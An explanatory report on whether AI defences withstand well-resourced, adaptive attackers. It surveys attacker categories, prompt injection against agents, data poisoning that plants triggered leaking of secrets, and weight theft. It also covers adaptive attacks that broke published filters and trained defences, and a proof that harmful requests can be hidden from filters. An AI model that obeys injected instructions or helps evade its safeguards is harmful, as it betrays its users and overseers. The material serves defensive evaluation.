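# Can AI defences hold against well-resourced attackers who build customised attacks?

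## Who the well-resourced attackers are and what they attack

Companies that build AI models filter what users send and what the models return, watch accounts for signs of abuse, guard the computers that hold the models, and train the models to refuse harmful requests. They mostly build and test these defences against published attacks. A state agency, a rich company or a skilled criminal group can instead study one defence and build an attack for it. Specialists disagree about whether any current defence holds up against such an attack.

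Attackers range from a person who copies a jailbreak from an internet forum and pastes it into a chatbot to a funded team that spends months on one company's defence. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a safeguard is any measure against such help, such as refusal training, filters or account monitoring. The copied jailbreak worked on some model once, but the person using it usually does not know why and has nothing else to try if the company has since trained its model to recognise it. The funded team can work out which component blocks which request, hire people who know the subject, discard a hundred failed versions and keep quiet about the one that works.

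The forum user's jailbreak is a generic attack, one already in circulation that people use unchanged against many systems. The team builds a customised attack, one designed to defeat a particular defence or target. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on how the defence works or responds. An attacker could build a customised attack from a company's public documents and never revise it, but one with months to spend has little reason to stop there, and researchers call most customised attacks adaptive.

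Attackers outside the laboratory adapt too. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an espionage group that it links to the Russian state. The group used AI agents to check whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, to rewrite and retest the malware until none did. The group was evading ordinary security software rather than an AI safeguard, but it tested and revised its attack in the same way that laboratory attackers do.

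### A scale for attackers

The usual scale for an attacker's resources comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by a US research organisation. It sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on trade secrets, uses the same definitions. Each description is a rough upper limit, so an OC3 operation is at most about as capable as the team in its row.

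| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Expertise and means | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Limited professional expertise in information security; no existing infrastructure | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by better ones |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Broad competence in information security; personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
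| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Experienced professionals with major infrastructure; or an insider with less money but real access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial espionage, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations; legal cover and intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
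| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Expertise years ahead of public knowledge; infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The scale rates individual operations rather than the organisations behind them, so an experienced hacker who sends the same attack to thousands of addresses is running an OC1 operation. The leading states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a few at OC5. The categories are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. RAND pairs each category with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it.

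Criminals fall into the lower three categories. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) puts a lone amateur who runs email fraud at OC1, a crew of one to three people with about $10,000 at OC2, and a ten-person syndicate that attacks banks, retailers and telecom companies at OC3. One of its OC3 groups has about $1 million in resources and seeks ransoms averaging about $100,000. Because each ransom is much smaller than its budget, the group cannot spend the whole budget on each victim. It has to reuse its tools, which limits how far a criminal business will customise an attack even when it has the skill.

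Companies are harder to classify. RAND lists industrial espionage under OC3, but a large technology firm can spend far more than $1 million on an attack, though it normally lacks the legal cover and the power to intercept communications that OC4 attackers have. The best-documented cases concern distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges out of Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September 2026 it was attributing a much larger campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts between May and July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). These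 are one company's accusations against its competitors. If they are right, the attackers benefited more from volume and persistence than from any single clever input.

The attackers at OC4 and OC5 are states. RAND cites a US Department of Defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. Such states reuse the tools and access they build, so each further operation costs them much less than one built from scratch. They also use commercial AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, detected in September 2025, that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Public cases probably give a poor picture of the most capable attackers, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said that most highly resourced state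 attacks they knew of had never become public.

RAND designed the scale for the theft of model files. Headcount and budget are weak indicators of skill at persuading a model to comply, where one talented person may do better than a large team. The scale also defines its levels by comparing an operation with a team of a given size, but that team need not exist. Anthropic reports that individual operators working with AI agents now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, and that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. An operation can therefore reach OC3 with far fewer than ten people.

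Developers seldom say in their safety policies which of these attackers they plan for. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) extracts every description of an attacker who might seek help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the policies that twelve leading developers had in force in April 2026. Google DeepMind's policy mentions well-resourced state actors in its section on cyberattacks, whereas Amazon's describes a moderately skilled individual with an undergraduate's understanding. Magic, a smaller developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. This mixture of modest skill and ample money fits no single RAND category. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all.

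*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews twenty mechanisms for controlling models in use. Output filters, rate limits and similar measures cover casual and moderately skilled misusers well, but only three of the twenty mechanisms cover intelligence services and sophisticated criminal networks.

### What they attack

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) lists the many parties that supply material to an AI system: the company that runs the model, the sources of its training data, its customers, and the outside documents and services it consults. Any of them may be hostile. This gives a well-resourced attacker four main targets.

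The attackers who target misuse safeguards are the model's own users. They want help with work the provider has forbidden, such as making malware or a biological weapon. A serious project needs answers to many questions, so a funded team will look for a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Much of what such users want is labour rather than secret knowledge. For example, the espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI to survey targets, run phishing campaigns and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

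Agents are models with tools that let them read email, open files or run commands on a user's behalf. To be useful, they must read text written by strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in that text to make the agent act against its user. Rescorla gives the example of an email that, when the agent summarises it, causes the agent to send the user's other emails to the attacker. The victim is a particular person or organisation, and the attacker wants what the agent can reach: private data, the power to change or delete files, or the ability to send messages in the user's name. An intelligence service that could do this to a ministry's assistant could get the ministry's emails without breaking into its mail server.

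Attackers can also tamper with training data, though this is slower. Developers collect much of this data from public websites and commercial suppliers, and an attacker who plants material there may change what the finished model does. The attacker may want to damage the model generally or give it a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack on the developer itself, in which poisoned data leads a model to gather and leak the company's research secrets when triggered. Security staff at leading AI companies named this as a growing concern. The attacker has to wait for somebody to train a model on the planted material and deploy it, so the method suits organisations that plan over years.

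Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's filters, monitoring or terms of service, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. A thief also avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both early models by present standards, and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). A rival company gains the results of years of research, and a state gains a capability that nobody else can switch off. Distillation gives an attacker some of the same benefits without a break-in, because the attacker ends up with its own model that imitates the original.

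### How much the attacker can see

The same defence can be easy or hard to attack, depending on what it reveals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, distinguishes three levels of access.

With full access, which researchers call white-box, the attacker holds the weights, can watch the model's internal states and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how small changes in an input would move the output, which helps the attacker choose which changes to try. One standard method still needs 256,000 queries to the model, 512 at each of 500 steps, to tune a suffix of just 20 tokens. A company might notice that many queries on its own service but not on the attacker's machines. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable against language models, because text cannot be changed gradually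 and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. The greater advantage of full access is that the attacker can run the model without its filters and retrain it instead of searching for an input that gets past it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, has this access.

An attacker with access to scores sends inputs from outside the system and sees the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs. If a filter's confidence that a message is harmful falls from 99% to 90%, the filter still blocks the message, but the attacker learns that the last change of wording helped. A program can repeat this thousands of times and keep the changes that lower the filter's confidence. When Nasr and colleagues tested filters, they fed the filter's confidence back to their search program.

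An attacker who sees only the final answer learns whether an attempt worked, but not how close it came. Ordinary chatbot customers are generally in this position. They need more guesses, and the provider can see every one. The limited feedback slows an automated search far more than it slows a person, who can read a refusal and form a theory about it. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public red-teaming contest with more than 500 participants. Despite having limited information and feedback, the participants together succeeded in every scenario.

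Well-resourced attackers can also gain more access. A team can spread its guesses across thousands of accounts, recruit an employee, or practise on an open-weight model that resembles the target.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Knowing how a defence works is a separate advantage from having access to the model, and security engineers assume that the attacker has this knowledge. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key more easily than it can replace a design that the enemy has learned by capturing a machine or bribing a clerk. The designs of AI defences also leak because companies describe them in papers, staff change jobs, and patient users can infer a good deal from what gets blocked.

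Attackers did better against a defence called MELON when they knew its design, but most attacks still succeeded without knowledge of it. MELON protects agents from prompt injection by running the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action must have come from the material it was reading and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The method depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with an automated search that had no knowledge of the defence, and it succeeded in 76% of attempts. When they gave the search full knowledge of the design, the rate rose to 95%.

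Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to learn whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Many real systems do rely on attacks needing too much computation, and modern encryption is safe because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. But an OC3 budget easily covers 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors, so a defence that falls to such an attack lacks that protection. Another reason to assume a strong attacker is that capable attackers look for the one weakness a test left out, whereas measuring the average attack only shows a defender how the system fares against people who did not study it.

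A defence can fail this severe standard and still be useful. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters stop some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. But testing a defence against last year's jailbreaks cannot show whether it would hold against states or organised criminals.

### The question and four answers

Unless threats of retaliation can deter these attackers, a defender must ask whether any defence will hold against a team that knows its design, has months and money, and needs to succeed only once. Some researchers say no defence survives an attack built to defeat it. Others say defences work by making attacks so slow and expensive that most attackers give up or go elsewhere. A third group expects every model to fail under pressure and relies on strict limits on what the system around it can do, such as which files it may open and whom it may message. Still others think the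 strength of the safeguards hardly matters against states, which will bypass them by stealing the weights or using models that have none.

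## The view that no defence survives an attack made to defeat it

Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and various co-authors have been breaking published defences for machine learning systems since 2017. Designers repeatedly report that their defence stops nearly every attack they tried, and then someone who has studied the defence defeats it. Carlini, Tramèr, Milad Nasr and their colleagues conclude that success against known attacks is very weak evidence of how a defence will fare against an attack designed to defeat it.

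Their case rests on a long record of broken defences and on an asymmetry between attacker and defender. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists. Past failures cannot prove that the next defence will fail, and the group does not claim that they can. Their working rule is to trust a defence only after skilled people who know its design have tried hard to break it and failed.

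### The record in image recognition

The record of attacks on defences begins with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. Changing a photograph's pixels very slightly can make a classifier mislabel it, even though a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Formally, if x is a picture with correct label y, and f is the classifier, an adversarial example is a picture x′ within a small distance ε of x for which f(x′) ≠ y. The usual attack computes how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

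In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods, from seven recent papers, for detecting pictures altered to fool a classifier, and evaded all ten. One detector was a second neural network that learned to tell altered pictures from natural ones. On handwritten digits, it was about 98% accurate against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, in which "altered" was one more category to avoid, and ran their ordinary attack on it. It succeeded every time, and the changes to the pictures grew by only about 10%. Against an attacker who knew the design, five of the ten methods added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

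Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers all claimed they could resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on disrupting the gradient, which the attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel. Some added a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others used so many stages of computation that the gradient became extremely small or large. This stopped the standard attack, but pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and the attacker only needed another way to find them.

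Some defences clean up a picture before classifying it. If the cleaning step g barely changes the picture x, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can run g as normal on the forward pass and treat it as making no change when computing the gradient on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many repetitions. For defences that use randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

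Researchers responded to the criticism by testing more of their own defences against adaptive attacks. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They picked thirteen defences from the main conferences and defeated all of them, although almost all had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. Many of those designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set their attack to maximise a quantity that did not track success, so the attack could have failed even if it found the maximum. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers, and every team acknowledged that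 the attacks worked except one, which never replied.

Most of these defences looked strong because they interfered with the particular way existing attacks worked. Some detectors learned to recognise the traces that certain methods leave, and other defences scrambled the gradients that one kind of search uses. The classifier still made the same underlying mistakes, and an attacker who switched methods could exploit them again.

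This view should be qualified, because some image defences do survive such attacks within narrow limits. Two of the nine defences from 2018 used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers. The better of the two still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack, and Athalye and his co-authors could not refute its designers' claims. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no change below a given size can alter the label. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and that the changes covered by the proofs are typically smaller than those people already fail to notice.

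### From pictures to language models

An attack that alters a picture is limited because the result must still look like the original, but a jailbreak of a language model can be any text. Nobody has formally defined a harmful answer either, so a proof has no clear statement to certify. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper co-written by Carlini and Tramèr, argues that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warns that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

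Language models also create difficulties for attackers, because the automatic methods that broke image defences work badly on text. People still find the best jailbreaks by hand. Early results gave little sign that this difficulty protects language models. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, attacked eight defences for agents and succeeded more than half the time against each.

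The largest test came in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. They have since published the work at USENIX Security 2026, a major computer security conference. For most of the twelve defences, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type | Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
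| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an instruction that a program has tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions inside data | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents that use tools | 96% |
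| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers that flag suspicious text | 90% or more |
| Filtering | PIGuard | The same, with different training data | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Above 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

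The rows are not comparable with one another, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could. The useful comparison is between fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defence. Much of the work used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office and travel tasks while reading material that an attacker has tampered with. AgentDojo comes with a stock attack, which succeeded 1% of the time against one model protected by Spotlighting, while the adaptive search succeeded 99% of the time. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the stock attack succeeded 0% of the time and the search 75%.

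The prompting defences did not measurably change which attacks worked. Filters did somewhat better but also blocked much legitimate work. With the PIGuard filter, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

Nasr and colleagues also compared the search program with the people in their public contest, who competed for $20,000 in prizes. Both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The people collectively broke all of them, and the program broke 69%. Among participants who tried them all, the best broke 75%. Most individual attempts failed, however. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. A company watching its logs would have seen the defence stop nearly every attack, even though a few people knew how to beat it.

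### Why feedback defeats a fixed defence

Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of the possible wordings of a harmful request. If a developer tests it on 100 wordings picked at random, it will block all of them about nine times in ten. An attacker who guesses at random will need about a thousand attempts on average, which is tedious but possible. The attacker will need far fewer if each failure hints at what to change, and the filter stays the same until its owner updates it.

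Nasr and colleagues describe their attacks as a four-step loop: propose inputs, score the results, select the promising ones, and update the method of proposing. In their search program, one language model writes new inputs based on earlier attempts. A second model reads the target's responses and gives each attempt written comments and a score from 1 to 10. The program keeps a varied collection of the best attempts for the first model to improve. If each attempt received only a yes or no instead of a score, the program could not build on near misses, and the search would be close to random guessing.

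Another version uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model in response to its scores. Against Data Sentinel, that attacker had almost no success at first, so a short test would have missed the attack it later developed. Midway through training, it found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defence.

### KataGo

The board game Go provides the clearest demonstration, because a game has a definite winner and nobody needs to judge whether an answer was harmful. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacking program had unlimited queries to KataGo's neural network but no access to its weights.

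The attacker's first version got KataGo, playing without looking ahead, to pass too early and lose on points. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. Trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the new attacker won more than 97% of games against the unpatched program at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware.

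The attacking program plays Go poorly, and amateurs beat it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until just before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attack from the game records and used it unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. By the following May, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against a version that searched more deeply.

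*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three more thorough defences. The first was the special training, which KataGo's developer had kept up. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but the attacker won 92% of games after retraining with 8% of the computation used for the defence. The second was a nine-round arms race in which attacker and defender took turns to train. A new attacker, with under 5% of the defender's computation, beat the final program in 81% of games. The third was a program built on a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind caused the weakness. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

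Go ought to favour the defender. The rules allow only a limited set of moves, the program is much stronger than its opponents, and a beginner can learn to avoid the ring trick in minutes. If defences fail in Go, there is little reason to expect them to do better in open conversation. But the same experiments contain evidence against the strongest form of the view. The fresh attacker that won 81% of games won only 4% when the final program searched eight times as many positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that each defence increased the computing needed for an attack, and that stopping any fixed attack took little computing. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle was that finding those attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

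### A theoretical limit on filters

Experiments cannot show that filters must fail, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this, with a proof that uses ideas from cryptography. Its main theorem concerns a filter that reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to a language model.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic version, the maker multiplies two large secret primes p and q to get N, chooses a starting number x, and asks for the remainder when x raised to the power 2^t is divided by N. Anyone who does not know p and q has to start from x and square t times in a row, and extra computers do not help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker can use p and q to find the answer quickly.

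Suppose an attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle, and the puzzle inside innocent-looking text. A language model writes by choosing randomly among possible next words. The attacker can replace those random choices with ones set by the puzzle's digits, which also look random, so the result reads like any other prompt. A model built for the purpose recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that has much less time than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one.

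The theorem states that for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter lets most innocent prompts through, and that its makers can query the model but the filter cannot use the model's full internals. A companion theorem on output filters states that for every model there is another of similar speed, and some standard of harm, for which no efficient filter can separate harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

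The theorems prove that such models exist, but do not show that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that their model behaves in a contrived way. An ordinary user cannot make a company's model decode hidden puzzles if it has not learned to, although someone who had tampered with its training might. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses often become real ones, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that looked like a curiosity until someone used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. The main theorem does not cover a filter that is as powerful as the model or that reads the model's internal signals. It rules out a general guarantee for external filters less powerful than the model, but does not estimate how often a particular filter will fail. The experiments are a better guide to that.

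### Fixed and adaptive tests in 2026

Newer models still fail more often when attackers can adapt, but some fail much less often than the twelve defences did. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against AI attackers in 21 scenarios. Only 0–1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first message, but 8.3–19.0% succeeded when the attacker had 15 rounds in which to read earlier replies and change its approach. The defending model kept no memory between rounds, so the attacker could not wear it down through a long conversation.

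Attackers beat Opus and GPT-5.4 at similar rates overall, but the averages hid weak spots. In one scenario, attackers beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with one attacker will miss many of them.

Cisco compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 commercial models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, longer conversations raised the attack success rate from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few per cent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4. The rate against Claude models in longer conversations was between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova models resisted long conversations better than single prompts. An attacker with many turns can always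 stop after one, so the Nova result implies that the two sets of attacks must have differed in more than length. The gaps therefore do not measure the effect of persistence alone.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the adaptive testing of defences against prompt injection. Their program's only feedback is whether an injection succeeded, and it is given no information about which defence is in place. Five of the ten defences they tested had kept the stock attack's success rate near zero on GPT-4o mini. The program found successful attacks on four of these, and raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. The fifth, Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take, held. Attacks worked best when the user had left the choice of action open, for instance by telling the agent to do whatever a message asked.

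Two other results suggest that designers who take adaptive attacks seriously can do better. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, broke a defence that checks a model's internal signals for signs of a jailbreak, raising attack success from a reported 0% to as much as 53%. They then built a replacement that examines more of those signals, and attacked it with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a model trained against an attacking model that was also learning. This training reduced the success rates of three published attack methods from 45–62% to 7–25%.

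In both cases the designers tested their own defence, and the thirteen defences of 2020 show that passing such a test can mean little. The second test also used existing methods that nobody had adapted to the new defence, which is the practice Nasr and colleagues object to. Earlier defences passed the same kind of test shortly before they were broken.

### How far the evidence reaches

Nasr and colleagues examined each defence in isolation, whereas a company would normally combine several and monitor accounts. They reply that stacking filters does not solve the problem because their attacks also got through combinations. Their results partly support this. When they ran the external defences on a model with MetaSecAlign's special training, so that each attack faced two defences, the search still succeeded at least 64% of the time. But they did not test a commercial system with account bans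 and human investigators, or the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic uses to screen exchanges with Claude.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, so their results also leave open how much protection a defence provides in practice. However, successful searches on AgentDojo typically needed few queries, with the median before the first success ranging from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defence. GPT-5 Mini was harder to beat, with attack success rates as low as 47% under some defences. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger attack budget would break it too, but they did not test this.

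A successful attack in a test may also be of little use to a criminal. The test for StruQ only required the model to print a set phrase. For jailbreaks, researchers usually let another AI model decide whether an answer was harmful, and Rando and colleagues admit that such judges often count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a useless one. People without expert knowledge also struggle to judge answers, since they cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand to confirm that the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring, but this does not establish that a jailbroken answer would have helped anyone build a weapon. The objection is much weaker for prompt injection, where success means that the agent sent the email or deleted the file.

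The largest gap in the evidence comes from the choice of defences to test. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks on them could not have succeeded in most of their scenarios. Carlini and Tramèr, the people most closely associated with this view, helped to create one of these designs, CaMeL, and describe such systems as useful for a limited range of tasks. They therefore accept that some defences hold when they restrict what an agent can do. The failures they have recorded mainly involve defences that try to recognise an attack or train a model to resist it.

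### What a credible test requires

A credible test follows Kerckhoffs's principle and assumes that attackers know the design. They should attack the whole system, try simple methods before elaborate ones, and check that their attack is working properly. Athalye and his co-authors list warning signs for tests of image defences. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, and one who can see inside the model should never do worse than one who cannot. If either condition is not met, the attack is probably faulty and the test is not evidence that the defence works.

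Nasr and colleagues want companies to give human attackers full details of every defence. They advise academic designers to try to break their own defences and to publish code so that others can try too. People should check by hand the outputs that automatic judges classify as harmful. Testers should also report how many legitimate requests the defence blocks, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. A defence that passes has still only survived the attacks tried so far. Developers should not keep training a defence against the testers' attack programs until it passes, because that would turn an adaptive test into a fixed one.

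Researchers disagree about how far adaptive attacks can be automated. Tramèr and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that they cannot be, because each defence needs its own attack. Ma and colleagues complain that the attacks of Nasr and colleagues often needed human involvement, so others can neither reproduce them nor run them at scale. Ma's own program is repeatable and takes few resources to run, but it found attacks on PIGuard only 28% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached between 49% and 71%, though they gave their search access to the filter's confidence scores and used different models and tasks. A low score from a test like Ma's may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak.

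## The view that defences work by making attacks expensive

A defence that attackers can break is still worth having if breaking it takes more time and money than success is worth to them. The safeguards teams at AI companies largely work on this principle, and they do not claim that their filters are unbreakable. When Anthropic announced its 2026 filters, it wrote that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) makes the narrower claim that the few universal jailbreaks that get past the company's filters take far more effort to find.

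Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences, tested whether a well-equipped attacker could get through at all. Safeguards teams want to know how many of the people who want to get through have the resources to do it. A filter that Nasr and colleagues can break can still stop most people who would misuse the model.

### When an attack pays

Suppose an attacker develops a method once, at a cost D, and uses it on n targets. Each use costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each success is worth V to the attacker. The attack pays when

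n × p × V > D + n × c

Dividing both sides by n gives the condition for each target:

p × V > D/n + c

An attack is worthwhile only if the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost per target plus that target's share of the development cost. A defender can try to change any of these quantities. Stronger filters raise the development cost and lower the chance of success, closing suspicious accounts raises the cost per target, and repairing a weakness soon after someone exploits it leaves fewer targets to share the development cost. The value of success falls if a jailbroken model gives worse answers than an ordinary one.

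In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used this kind of reasoning to explain why only a small fraction of internet users seemed to come to harm each year. Close to two billion people were online, and many of them neglected even basic security. Security engineers usually imagine one attacker studying one user and going for the weakest point. If most attacks worked that way, nearly everyone who neglected basic security should have been a victim.

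Herley's explanation is that attackers have costs too. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Once a criminal has the equipment in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs little more than sending five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reported from Herley's talk on the paper. Most of the cost is D, which is spread across all the targets. A targeted attack takes work on each victim, so the attacker pays a large c for each one and reaches far fewer people. To make up for this, the attacker must pick victims worth much more than average, which works only if outsiders can see who the valuable victims are and a few people hold most of the value.

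Many attacks that look easy therefore never happen. If a bank customer used their dog's name as a password, someone who learned the name could empty the account. But *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a later Microsoft paper, points out that finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

The argument applies fairly well to prompt injection against ordinary users, whose inboxes are mostly not worth a customised attack. It applies less well to a leading AI model, because everybody knows the model is valuable and one good jailbreak can be reused for any number of projects. Herley also limited the argument to criminals who want money. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) accepts that defending against every possible attack is appropriate in settings that need high assurance.

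An example with invented figures shows which attackers a higher cost stops. A jailbreak that helps with hacking costs $500 to develop, until a new filter raises the cost to $50,000. An amateur wants to use it on one victim, a criminal group on twenty, and a state on one foreign ministry.

| Attacker | Targets (n) | Chance of success (p) | Value of a success (V) | Cost per target (c) | Expected gain | Total cost before | Total cost after |
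|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | 50% | $2,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $600 | $50,100 |
| Criminal group | 20 | 5% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $100,000 | $40,500 | $90,000 |
| State | 1 | 10% | $50 million | $500,000 | $5 million | $500,500 | $550,000 |

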